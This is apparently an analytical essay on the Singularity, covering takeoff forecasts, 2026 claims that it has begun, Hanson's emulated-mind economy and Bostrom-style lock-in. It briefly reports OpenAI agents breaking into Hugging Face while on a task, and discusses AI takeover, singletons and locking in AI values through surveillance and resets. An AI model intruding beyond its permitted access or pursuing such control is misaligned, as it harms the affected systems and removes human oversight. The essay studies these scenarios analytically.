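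Ramez Naam, who had defended Stross's scepticism years earlier, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is measuring the same thing as Davidson and Houlden, his result puts the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of their range. He published this in September, before METR's estimate, and said he could well be wrong.

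In November, Naam (2026) examined forecasts that extend METR's measure of task length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, these forecasts give tasks 33 times as long as agents manage in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. A constant gap would only delay a takeoff, since about five doublings of task length would make up a 33-fold difference. His stronger point is that the gap is growing, because real task lengths at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This trend is the right thing to look at, though the evidence for it covers only four months.

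### How long would a takeoff last?

Forecasts range from a takeoff lasting months to no takeoff at all. In one model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as Thorstad describes it, AI doubles in intelligence in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and would reach infinite intelligence at 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year.

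In a later 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress a software explosion would compress into a year once AI had completely taken over AI research. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that the year would bring more than three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would bring more than ten. So even forecasters who take the explosion seriously mostly expect it to last months or years. Naam expects very rapid progress but no explosion.

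The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, doubted that the speed of a takeoff mattered much in practice, because the AI of 2040 would look godlike either way. Speed would matter a good deal to anyone hoping to correct a mistake along the way, but Smith is right that a slow takeoff can still change almost everything.

Part of the disagreement is about when to start measuring. The usual starting point is human level, but the AI of 2026 passes it at different times for different tasks. OpenAI's plan allows eighteen months to get from an automated research intern to an automated researcher, which is the same time the entire explosion takes in Bostrom's model. The same events will therefore look like a slow takeoff to someone who measures from the intern, but may look like a fast one to someone who measures from the point when machines can do every part of AI research.

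## The claim that the Singularity has begun or is already past

People who disagree about when a takeoff starts may also disagree about whether it is over. Several writers place the Singularity in the past, while some leaders of AI companies say it is happening now. Nobody disputes the history behind the first claim, so the argument is mostly about whether to call those events the Singularity. The second claim is easier to check because scientific results and economic growth can be measured.

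### A Singularity with steamboats

In an editorial for Postscripts magazine, the science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued that the Singularity had already happened and that "we missed it". His evidence was his mother's life. She grew up in a small town in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city, which the family visited once a year by overnight steamboat. Music at home meant someone playing the parlour piano. Then the family heard the tenor Enrico Caruso on a record, an uncle telephoned from twelve miles away, and President Roosevelt spoke on the radio. When her son married in New York, she flew there in three hours.

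Bisson thought the curve of change began with printing about 500 years ago, shot up around 1900 and has since flattened. On this view, later inventions only refine earlier ones, as the iPod does the wind-up gramophone. Bisson's Singularity is the inflexion point on Sandberg's list. It transformed daily life within one lifetime, much faster than farming spread but far slower than Vinge's month or two. Bisson doesn't discuss whether anyone could reverse it.

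Late in life, Bisson's mother's mind often wandered back to her childhood. One night he drove her around the town's new bypass, past the neon signs, and she sat up and asked, "What happened here?" Bisson's answer is that the Singularity happened. But her life is also good evidence against this, because she had used telephones, televisions and aeroplanes for decades with the mind she was born with. Vinge made the same point more generally in 1998, writing that "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could accommodate past technological horizons. He expected the next change to be too large for the mind to accommodate, at least for people who stayed as they were.

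Bisson also wrote that computers would never tell us anything "that we haven't told them to tell us". The mathematical results of 2026 have refuted that, so the flattening he described was at most a pause.

### Markets, bureaucracies and companies

The statistician Cosma Shalizi dates the Singularity earlier and cares more about institutions than gadgets. In the blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) identified it with the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and declared it over by the end of 1918. He checked that period against the usual description of the Singularity, point by point. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict where it would lead. Ways of life and thought changed in disorienting ways, distance mattered far less, and people embraced a fusion with machines.

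His most interesting item is the creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems" for processing information and controlling people, by which he means markets and bureaucracies. These calculate constantly, keep expanding, and treat even the people who make them up as disposable. Shaviro read the Vile Offspring in *Accelerando* in much the same way.

Of the past events proposed as the Singularity, Shalizi's candidate, the industrial revolution, has the strongest case on magnitude. It was also practically irreversible, because the world could not feed its present population without industry, though Shalizi does not make this point himself. It took more than a century, so it was not sudden. Shalizi also concedes that the networks he describes are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so his Singularity lacks the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential.

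In a post to the 1998 debate with the subject line "been there, done that", Damien Sullivan (1998) thought that companies already supplied superhuman intelligence. He observed that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. Its chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier processing. Sullivan described the Western economy as an ocean of minds exchanging thoughts through language, writing and prices, in which an enormous organisation had formed to send people to the Moon, then dissolved when nobody could sustain it.

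Sullivan expected direct links between brains to revolutionise individual lives but change much less above the human level. Humanity might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only "a modest increase in GNP".

Nobody understands the whole of a 747, but every part has an engineer who understands it and can explain it to the others. Thinking in a company also happens at the speed of its staff and their meetings. Companies became possible only after language, money, writing and law, so Sullivan's Singularity is the least sudden of the three. A single company is easy to dissolve, but reversing the change would mean giving up the institutions that allow new ones to form, which would be much harder.

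Sullivan's idea was harder for Vinge to reject because he counted Metaman, the gradual merger of people and machines, as one possible route to the Singularity, and the existing economy differs from Metaman mainly in degree. Vinge recalled that at a 1982 AI conference, someone in the audience had said the Metaman version happened centuries ago.

People who lived through these changes can describe them, but that alone doesn't rule the changes out as Singularities. If Moravec was right, people who improved their minds along with the machines could describe a real Singularity too. A fairer test is whether someone from before the change, with an unaltered mind, could follow the description. Bisson's mother could, and a patient clerk from 1780 could probably learn how a railway or a stock exchange works. By Vinge's definition, then, none of the three was a Singularity, though Shalizi's was a break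 in history.

### Altman's gentle version

The best-known claim that the Singularity is under way comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that life was so far much less weird than one would expect. People still died of disease, and robots were not yet walking the streets.

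*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Altman's argument at length. Altman first claimed that the least likely part of the work is done. He said the insights behind OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3 were hard to reach but would take people very far. He then described several feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money it earns pays for more data centres. Later, robots might run the whole supply chain that produces more robots and chips. He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026, and thought robots might do tasks in the real world in 2027.

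Altman thought people living through the Singularity would feel no sudden break, because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He wrote that the change is hard to imagine in advance but will probably feel "impressive but manageable" as it happens. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and he hoped that jobs a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us.

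Altman describes the same smooth curve as Kurzweil and adds where we are on it now. His image of an event horizon is fair for a threshold that people cross without noticing, but it also implies that the change is irreversible, and he gave no argument for that.

It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against Altman's claim. If people soon get used to every wonder, life in 2026 would feel fairly ordinary whether or not a takeoff had started. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that on Altman's view anyone could treat each new capability as another sign of the transformation.

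### What the critics said

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that Altman's claim about the event horizon set off a heated debate on social media, and thought that new research on self-improving AI supported the claim. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that a takeoff might have started but not that it would be gentle. He pointed out that people loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC, and probably in 100,000 BC. Predicting that they will still do so in the 2030s is therefore little more than predicting that they will be alive.

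Altman also wrote that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz replied that nobody adapts to decapitation, or to losing the resources they need to live. He also did not believe in the slow merging of people and machines that Altman expected. In chess, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone for a time, but eventually the human added nothing. The chess example is also a problem for Vinge, who had hoped that such partnerships would let people keep up.

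Robin Hanson responded to Altman's remark that scientists already called themselves two or three times more productive by asking whether their wages shouldn't have risen as much. This is a reasonable check on what people say about their own productivity, but not a decisive one, because wages can take years to respond and employers may keep most of the gain.

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post thought the world still seemed normal because AI had no body. The reader expected the real weirdness to begin when someone could call a plumber and have five drones arrive and fix the pipe within half an hour. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, and described Altman's central thesis as AI being "all upside". This is a little unfair, since Altman did mention safety problems that need solving. He planned to solve them and then make superintelligence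 cheap and widely available, but Mowshowitz complained that he never said how.

### Who said it had begun in 2026

Many more business leaders used the word "singularity" in 2026. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects most of these statements. The last one comes from an interview with Altman reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Speaker | When | Where they placed the world |
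|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January | "we have entered the singularity" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July | "in the singularity" |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August | In the Singularity since 1 January |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October | In a Singularity that began this year |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By November | "in the foothills of the singularity" |
| Sam Altman | December | "on the eve of the singularity" |

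The Collisons, who founded the payments company Stripe, name a specific day for the start of the Singularity, whereas the drinkers in *Accelerando* couldn't agree on the century (one of them chose 1969). *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that the Collisons' letter to investors used the word for a major inflection point in long-term trends. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 per cent in a year, and the typical new customer earned 50 per cent more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage.

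These striking figures come from a company whose customers are unusually likely to be building AI products. In nationwide US census data, the number of one-person firms has risen about 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. The Collisons' investors were also hearing that such an important time was a good reason for Stripe to stay private.

Altman's three statements are hard to reconcile. Someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity, so he could be past the horizon in 2025 and about to reach the singularity in December 2026, but not already in it in July. He probably wasn't using the word so precisely. In the December interview he also called for common limits on how fast AI may improve itself, which makes sense only if people can still slow the process down.

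After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Fortune that the Singularity had not arrived. He said it would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's view is closer to Vinge's than Altman's is, since Vinge thought a superhuman machine would not be anybody's tool.

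Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case that the Singularity has begun, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In the published text (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*), he defined the Singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that run laboratory equipment. He quoted Vinge in support, but the quoted sentence starts "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and Clark said much less about that cause than about the effect Vinge predicted.

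The economist John Quiggin (2026) disagreed two days later in *The Singularity has been postponed*. He compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away, and reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil. In mathematics, it is hard to argue that superhuman AI is still twenty years away.

### A great year for theorems

In October, Kahn reports, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. A month earlier it had published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?" (A mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit.)

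On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that the proof came from work with Claude, the company's model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

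*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) bases its case on that single week. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation, five hours apart, and a historian used an OpenAI model to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Bauschard wrote that any one of these would have led the news a few years earlier. Altman made the same point about wonders becoming routine, but Bauschard's version is more persuasive because it gives specific examples.

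### An ordinary year for output

The economic record is much less dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in American output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the highest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary widely, and growth over the whole year was 2.4 per cent, compared with an average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. If that difference lasted ten years, workers would be about 2 per cent more productive than under the old trend.

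The American economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). At that rate, output would take more than sixteen years to double. World output has been growing by roughly 3 per cent a year. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires it to double in four years, or grow by about 19 per cent a year.

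Workers' share of output does fit the claim that the Singularity has begun. They received 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Capital's share has therefore risen, as one of Nordhaus's tests requires, but productivity has not accelerated. Capital's share was already rising in his older data, so AI may have contributed little to the increase.

Economists who take AI seriously expected this mismatch. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but think economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely within ten to fifteen years. Their baseline is 4 or 5 per cent, which they call massive. Part of the reason must be that physical processes take time. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, mentions a lung drug created with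 AI. The first patient in a new trial of the drug received a dose in September. However quickly the software found the molecule, the trial will still follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

The writer Dan Davies gives another reason in *mathematics and compounding* (2026). If AI replaces every lawyer by 2030, it can't replace them all again in 2031. The replacement would raise output once, but sustained growth needs a new increase every year. In 1998, Hanson made the same distinction between the level of output and its growth rate. Research may be an exception, because a permanent increase in the number of capable researchers can keep producing new ideas. Even then, growth will rise only if those ideas are put to use in the economy.

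Altman told his interviewers in December that GDP might even fall while people's lives got much better, because AI makes things so cheap. Statisticians already adjust output for falling prices, so cheapness alone wouldn't hide a boom. But GDP does leave out some things people get for free, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to it. Sullivan's economist, who notices only a modest rise in GNP, could be looking at a real transformation. People who say the Singularity has begun would then need another measure, such as how long people live or how many diseases doctors can cure, and Altman described curing even the common cold as something still to come.

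### Begun in what sense?

If "begun" means that AI has started to speed up its own development, the evidence supports the claim, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If it means that science has sped up, as Clark uses it, the claim holds for mathematics but is still mostly a forecast for medicine and materials. An economic Singularity has not begun on any of the measures above, except possibly labour's share.

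Vinge's sense of the Singularity combines superhuman intelligence with progress that becomes harder to understand. Machines now outperform the best people on some of the hardest problems in mathematics, which is superhuman intelligence within one field but well short of superintelligence. Mathematicians may need months or even years to work through OpenAI's papers, but they expect to understand what they read. Michael Rubinstein noted in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) that a version of the Riemann proof only 76,000 lines long appeared within five days of the original.

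Davies jokingly imagines a stranger stage, when the machines run out of human problems and start posing their own. A headline would report that one company's model had proved a conjecture posed by another company's model, and the reader's only comment would be that the computer had checked the proof and nobody understood either the proof or the conjecture. This is a fair description of what Vinge was predicting.

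## Hanson's emulated minds: a fast-growing society that can be described

Robin Hanson thinks that outsiders can understand a posthuman society, and he wrote *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) to show it. He assumes one new technology, cheap emulations of human brains ("ems"), and uses standard economics, engineering and social science to work out what would follow. In a talk with the same title, he said he would be happy if his account sounded more like a history textbook than a science-fiction film.

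### Why copying lowers wages and speeds up growth

Hanson compares emulation to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can make the new machine behave like the old one and then run the software without understanding it. To do this with a brain, engineers would need cheap parallel computers, a scan that shows which cells connect to which, and a model of how each type of cell responds to signals. Hanson thought all three might be ready within about a century. He assumed that nobody would understand the brain well enough to redesign it, so people could copy an emulated mind, delete it, change its speed and make small adjustments, but do little else.

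How suddenly ems arrive depends on which technology is ready last. If it is computers, everyone can watch ems gradually get cheaper. If it is the cell models, the scans and computers will already be good enough, and cheap ems could appear with little warning.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already explained why copying would push wages down. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to a new copy whenever she thinks the copy would find life worth living. The copy borrows the price of its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. If nobody stops her, she keeps making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to the least she would accept. Other lawyers might refuse to copy themselves, but many would lose their jobs anyway, and a large share of contract lawyers would be copies of her.

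The book extends this to the whole economy. Once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Hanson thinks only strong global regulation, with intrusive checks on what everyone's computers are running, could prevent this.

Copying would also speed up growth. Extra machines are of limited use without people to run them, but with ems, as in Hanson's earlier growth model, factories could produce the workers too. Hanson estimated how fast the economy would grow partly from past growth modes and partly from machine shops, which take one to three months to make machines worth as much as their own. In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, quotes his estimate of "an economic doubling time of 1 month".

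Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to shortages of natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people could have raised the same objection before farming or industry began, and that any city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly come to dominate the world. But the figure for machine shops doesn't cover the slower work of building mines, power stations and chip factories, so a doubling time of one month looks optimistic, at least for the early years. Copying would lower wages even if the economy took several years to double.

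### Life at a thousand times human speed

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson's best guess is that a typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a human. At that speed, two ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk normally, so much faster ems would notice delays when they talked to someone across the city. Much slower ems would have their jobs change before their careers were over.

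At that speed, a calendar month feels like 83 years to an em. An economy that doubles every month therefore grows by less than 1 per cent in each year the em experiences, which is slower than our own economy grows for us. The ems live in a fairly stable world even though its growth looks explosive to people outside.

Ems live in a few hot, extremely dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. An em that needs a physical body matched to its speed might have one about a millimetre tall, but most work in virtual offices. Virtual comforts cost almost nothing, so even poor ems are beautiful and never hungry or ill. But they work very hard, perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience.

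Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of this work. An em makes them at the start of a working day, and they end or retire by the time the day finishes. One of his examples is a plumber who remembers twenty years of working only two hours a day. Each morning a thousand copies set off and each did a two-hour job, for a total of 2,000 hours of work, but the plumber remembers only two of those hours because only one copy went on to the next day.

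Hanson compares the end of a spur to a party where you have taken a drug that will erase your memory of the evening. You could spend the last hour believing that you are about to die, or just thinking that you won't remember this tomorrow. He expects ems to take the calmer view because it would help them compete, but he doesn't claim that it is philosophically correct. The comparison leaves out an important difference. The person at the party wakes up the next morning, while the spur is survived only by someone who shares nearly all its past.

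Ems don't age physically, but Hanson thinks their minds would become less adaptable after a century or more of experience, so younger copies would replace them. The older ems could then retire at a lower speed, which costs less. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes an em with $10 in savings, when a year at normal speed costs $100. At a thousandth of that speed, a year costs ten cents, which a 1 per cent return on the savings would cover indefinitely. The em would experience about one week every twenty years and would be vulnerable to any war in the faster world.

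All the copies of one person form a clan, and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Members trust one another more than relatives do today, so clans borrow money, negotiate pay and take legal responsibility for their members. Employers usually copy whole teams, which keeps friends and colleagues together. Children are rare because copying a trained adult is quicker. Ems still marry, and they can look at older copies of themselves to see how a particular match is likely to turn out.

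Copying also allows new kinds of politics. Suppose a president wants to start a war for reasons that must stay secret. A copy of you and a copy of the president go into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains the reasons to yours. Your copy can send back only a yes or a no, so you learn whether the reasons would have convinced you without learning what they were.

Wages differ less between individuals than they do now, but speeds and lifespans differ far more. Fast ems form an upper class because they embody more wealth and win arguments. The slowest ems are present everywhere but can't affect much.

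Much of this is familiar because every em starts as a copy of a human. Ems swear, flatter their bosses, fall in love and tell stories about people who break the rules. But employers would choose to copy people as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists, and would prefer workaholics. Hanson also expects poverty to bring back the values of farming societies, including religion, hierarchy and hard work. He thinks ems' lives would be as different from ours as ours are from those of farmers. That is a very large change, but we could still understand it, unlike the flatworm at the opera in Vinge's comparison.

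### The people who stay biological

Ordinary humans would all have to retire at about the same time, because none could compete with ems for wages. But humans would start out owning nearly everything. If someone's investments kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Humans as a group would grow rich very quickly, even as their share of total wealth fell. Those who owned little except their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged beforehand for insurance or some way of sharing.

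Hanson thinks ems might leave humans alone for the same reason that we don't kill retired people and take their savings. Doing so would threaten laws and financial institutions that everyone relies on. Retired ems would also be slow and have savings to protect, so their interests would be similar to those of humans.

Caplan objected that a single human year would contain a great many em generations. If each had even a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he put the risk at about 40 per cent a year. That figure requires roughly a hundred generations a year, but at Hanson's typical speed there would be about forty generations of 25 years, which lowers the risk to 18 per cent, or 33 per cent over two years. This is still alarming. Hanson himself called peaceful retirement only "a reasonable hope", and in an October 2016 comment on Econlib he put the chance that ems would exterminate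 humanity within a year at no more than 30 per cent.

Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two by the calendar. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, he considers how long ordinary AI might take to catch up with ems. Three centuries of progress at the present rate would span about twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrived halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months at one a month. The ems would experience roughly a thousand years in that time. Hanson says little about what would come after the era ended.

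### Whether the copies would stay human

Alexander expected competition to change ems until nothing human was left in them. Researchers could test a change on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. Employers might suppress sexual desire, give workers the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or take control of the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. He thought such ems would not fall in love. Caplan thought employers wouldn't need to alter anyone, because they could copy the most docile people they found and threaten the copies with pain.

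Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias that human habits are more useful than they look. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and affection helps colleagues work together. He thought Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the sort of person employers would copy with few changes. He told Caplan that fear may motivate routine physical labour but not work that requires initiative. Slavery would also bring little profit, since a free em would cost hardly more than a slave.

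One reader pointed out that an em needing 10 per cent less computing power for the same work could take over a whole industry with its copies. When wages are close to running costs, employers would choose an em that is even slightly cheaper to run. Hanson's reply is therefore most convincing for the first few subjective decades. It is hard to believe that researchers would find only minor improvements in a thousand years of experiments on human minds, and he offered no long-term assurances.

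### How far social science can reach

Caplan also doubted that present theories could support so much detail. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory covers this. He thought at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong if employers chose the most robot-like workers. Hanson answered that people have varied greatly before. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet historians still understand them by comparing them with people today.

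Anders Sandberg thought social scientists had found more reliable general rules than outsiders realise, but perhaps not enough to rule out very different outcomes. He also warned, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, that extra detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. Hanson himself put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures where his main assumptions held.

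Some of Hanson's conclusions are stronger than others. His argument that wages fall because copying is cheap holds whatever the copies are like. His forecast that ems will be religious is much weaker, because it rests partly on a correlation between religion and productivity in present-day societies. Nobody knows whether that correlation would hold among copies of a thousand unusual people.

### AI without emulation

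The premise that ems arrive before human-level AI now looks doubtful. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability, so he expected it to be less than halfway there when ems appeared.

Alexander complained that Hanson preferred these conversations to surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level machines within fifty years, and that Hanson had asked no neuroscientists about emulation. He argued that engineers usually build something new before they can copy the biological version, as with aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings. Researchers at the time were still struggling to simulate a worm with only a few neurons. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), Peter McCluskey,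 who had commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, also listed the difficulty of understanding intelligence among the most uncertain assumptions.

Hanson later became more confident. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that old technologies often survive beside new ones, as walking has survived the car. Ems would run on the same hardware as AI and might keep the jobs that human minds do best. He thought the book would be relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income, and gave an 80 per cent chance that it would be a useful guide. But the claim he offered to bet on assumes that ems will arrive, because it concerns what happens after they become as cheap as human workers.

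By 2026 developers had built AI that does much of the work in AI research and has solved famous mathematical problems, while nobody had emulated a human brain. Ems might come later, perhaps with AI's help. But AI that could help scientists emulate a brain might also help them understand and redesign it, which Hanson's scenario assumes they can't do.

His economics of copying doesn't need brain emulation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson himself had argued that any machines able to do most mental work as well as people would be enough for very rapid growth. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the wage argument to AI with a common formula for output:

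Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

Here L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, and A is the level of technology. A worker's wage is roughly what one more worker would add to output. If a is 0.6 and AI multiplies the labour supply by a thousand while nothing else changes, wages fall by about 94 per cent. More capital or better technology could offset the fall. But if an AI can do everything a person can, that person can't earn much more than the AI costs to run.

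Other parts of Hanson's account are harder to apply to AI agents, which didn't begin as people who volunteered for a brain scan and have no human childhood to remember. They may never want to retire, which would remove one of his reasons for hoping they would protect retired humans.

### Three posthuman societies

Hanson's ems remain separate people who earn wages, marry and save for old age. Vinge's minds, by contrast, merge and share thoughts until it is hard to tell who is who, and Stross's minds trade in an economy that unaltered humans can't follow. Alexander wrote that Hanson's book explains what Stross had left unexplained. Hanson can describe his society because he assumes that nobody knows how to rebuild a mind. If ems learned how, some might merge as Vinge imagined, and others might remove parts of their own minds to compete, as people do to join Stross's Economics 2.0.

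## Lock-in: whether the outcome could be undone

Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two by the calendar, so a posthuman society could be temporary. Anyone who thinks the Singularity is irreversible has to explain why its outcome would last when so little else has. Kurzweil and Altman mostly don't address this. Nick Bostrom offered an explanation in his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, and others have since worked on the question in more detail.

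### Bostrom's tracks

As in his argument against unpredictability, Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it, barring a serious mistake, and would have enough technology to make the world match them. People tend to imagine that a sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and take up a worthier cause, which he regarded as at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it is hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

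The future would then depend on a fairly short list of values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an attractor, Bostrom's term for the state of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. His "track hypothesis" was that history could take any of several tracks, but once on one it would inexorably reach the attractor at the end. Someone who knew which track the world was on might still not know what the end looked like, because it is hard to work out, for example, how to arrange matter so that it contains the most pleasure.

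This argument is about permanence, so it would hold even if the world took a million years to reach its final state. But it works only if nobody can change the world's course. Rival superintelligences with different values might be able to, and Bostrom said only that he suspected there might not be several independent competitors.

### One agency at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, later called a world without such competitors a singleton, which he defined as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code might count if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

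A singleton could prevent arms races and other disasters that independent states struggle to avoid. But it would also remove the usual remedies for bad government, because it would have no neighbours. If a country ruins its economy today, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop challenges from within.

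Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence that a singleton would form, since many empires have also broken up. It is weaker still as evidence that a singleton would last. No human institution has kept the same aims for even ten thousand years, and Bostrom did not explain in detail how a future one could.

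### How an institution might last a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the future as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction would be one example. According to *What is lock in*, a post that compares definitions, the physicist Jess Riedel had earlier defined lock-in more narrowly, as what happens when a singleton based on artificial general intelligence (AGI) has values that never change. The 2023 paper takes AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and its argument doesn't require superintelligence.

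An institution meant to last has to preserve its goal exactly. Writing helps, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understands the goal and start a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up.

Computers can preserve such a mind by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a given digit has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks, the majority will be wrong about 1 time in 3,400 with three copies, about 1 in 100,000 with five, and about 1 in 2 billion with eleven. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

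Lock-in also requires staff who stay loyal to the institution's goals. Human regimes change when leaders die and their successors disagree with them, or when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems needn't age, and an institution could test their loyalty in thousands of simulated situations. Loyalty may matter more than ageing. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

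The systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and what they learned might change their values. To prevent this, an institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and take a majority vote. A very cautious institution could forbid any line of philosophy that unsettled its AI, or halt technological progress altogether.

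Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries defeated it. An institution that already dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and it could run enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so running one AI watcher around the clock would have cost nearly $88,000 a year, several times what the average person earns. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost less than $900 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found rival colonies in space.

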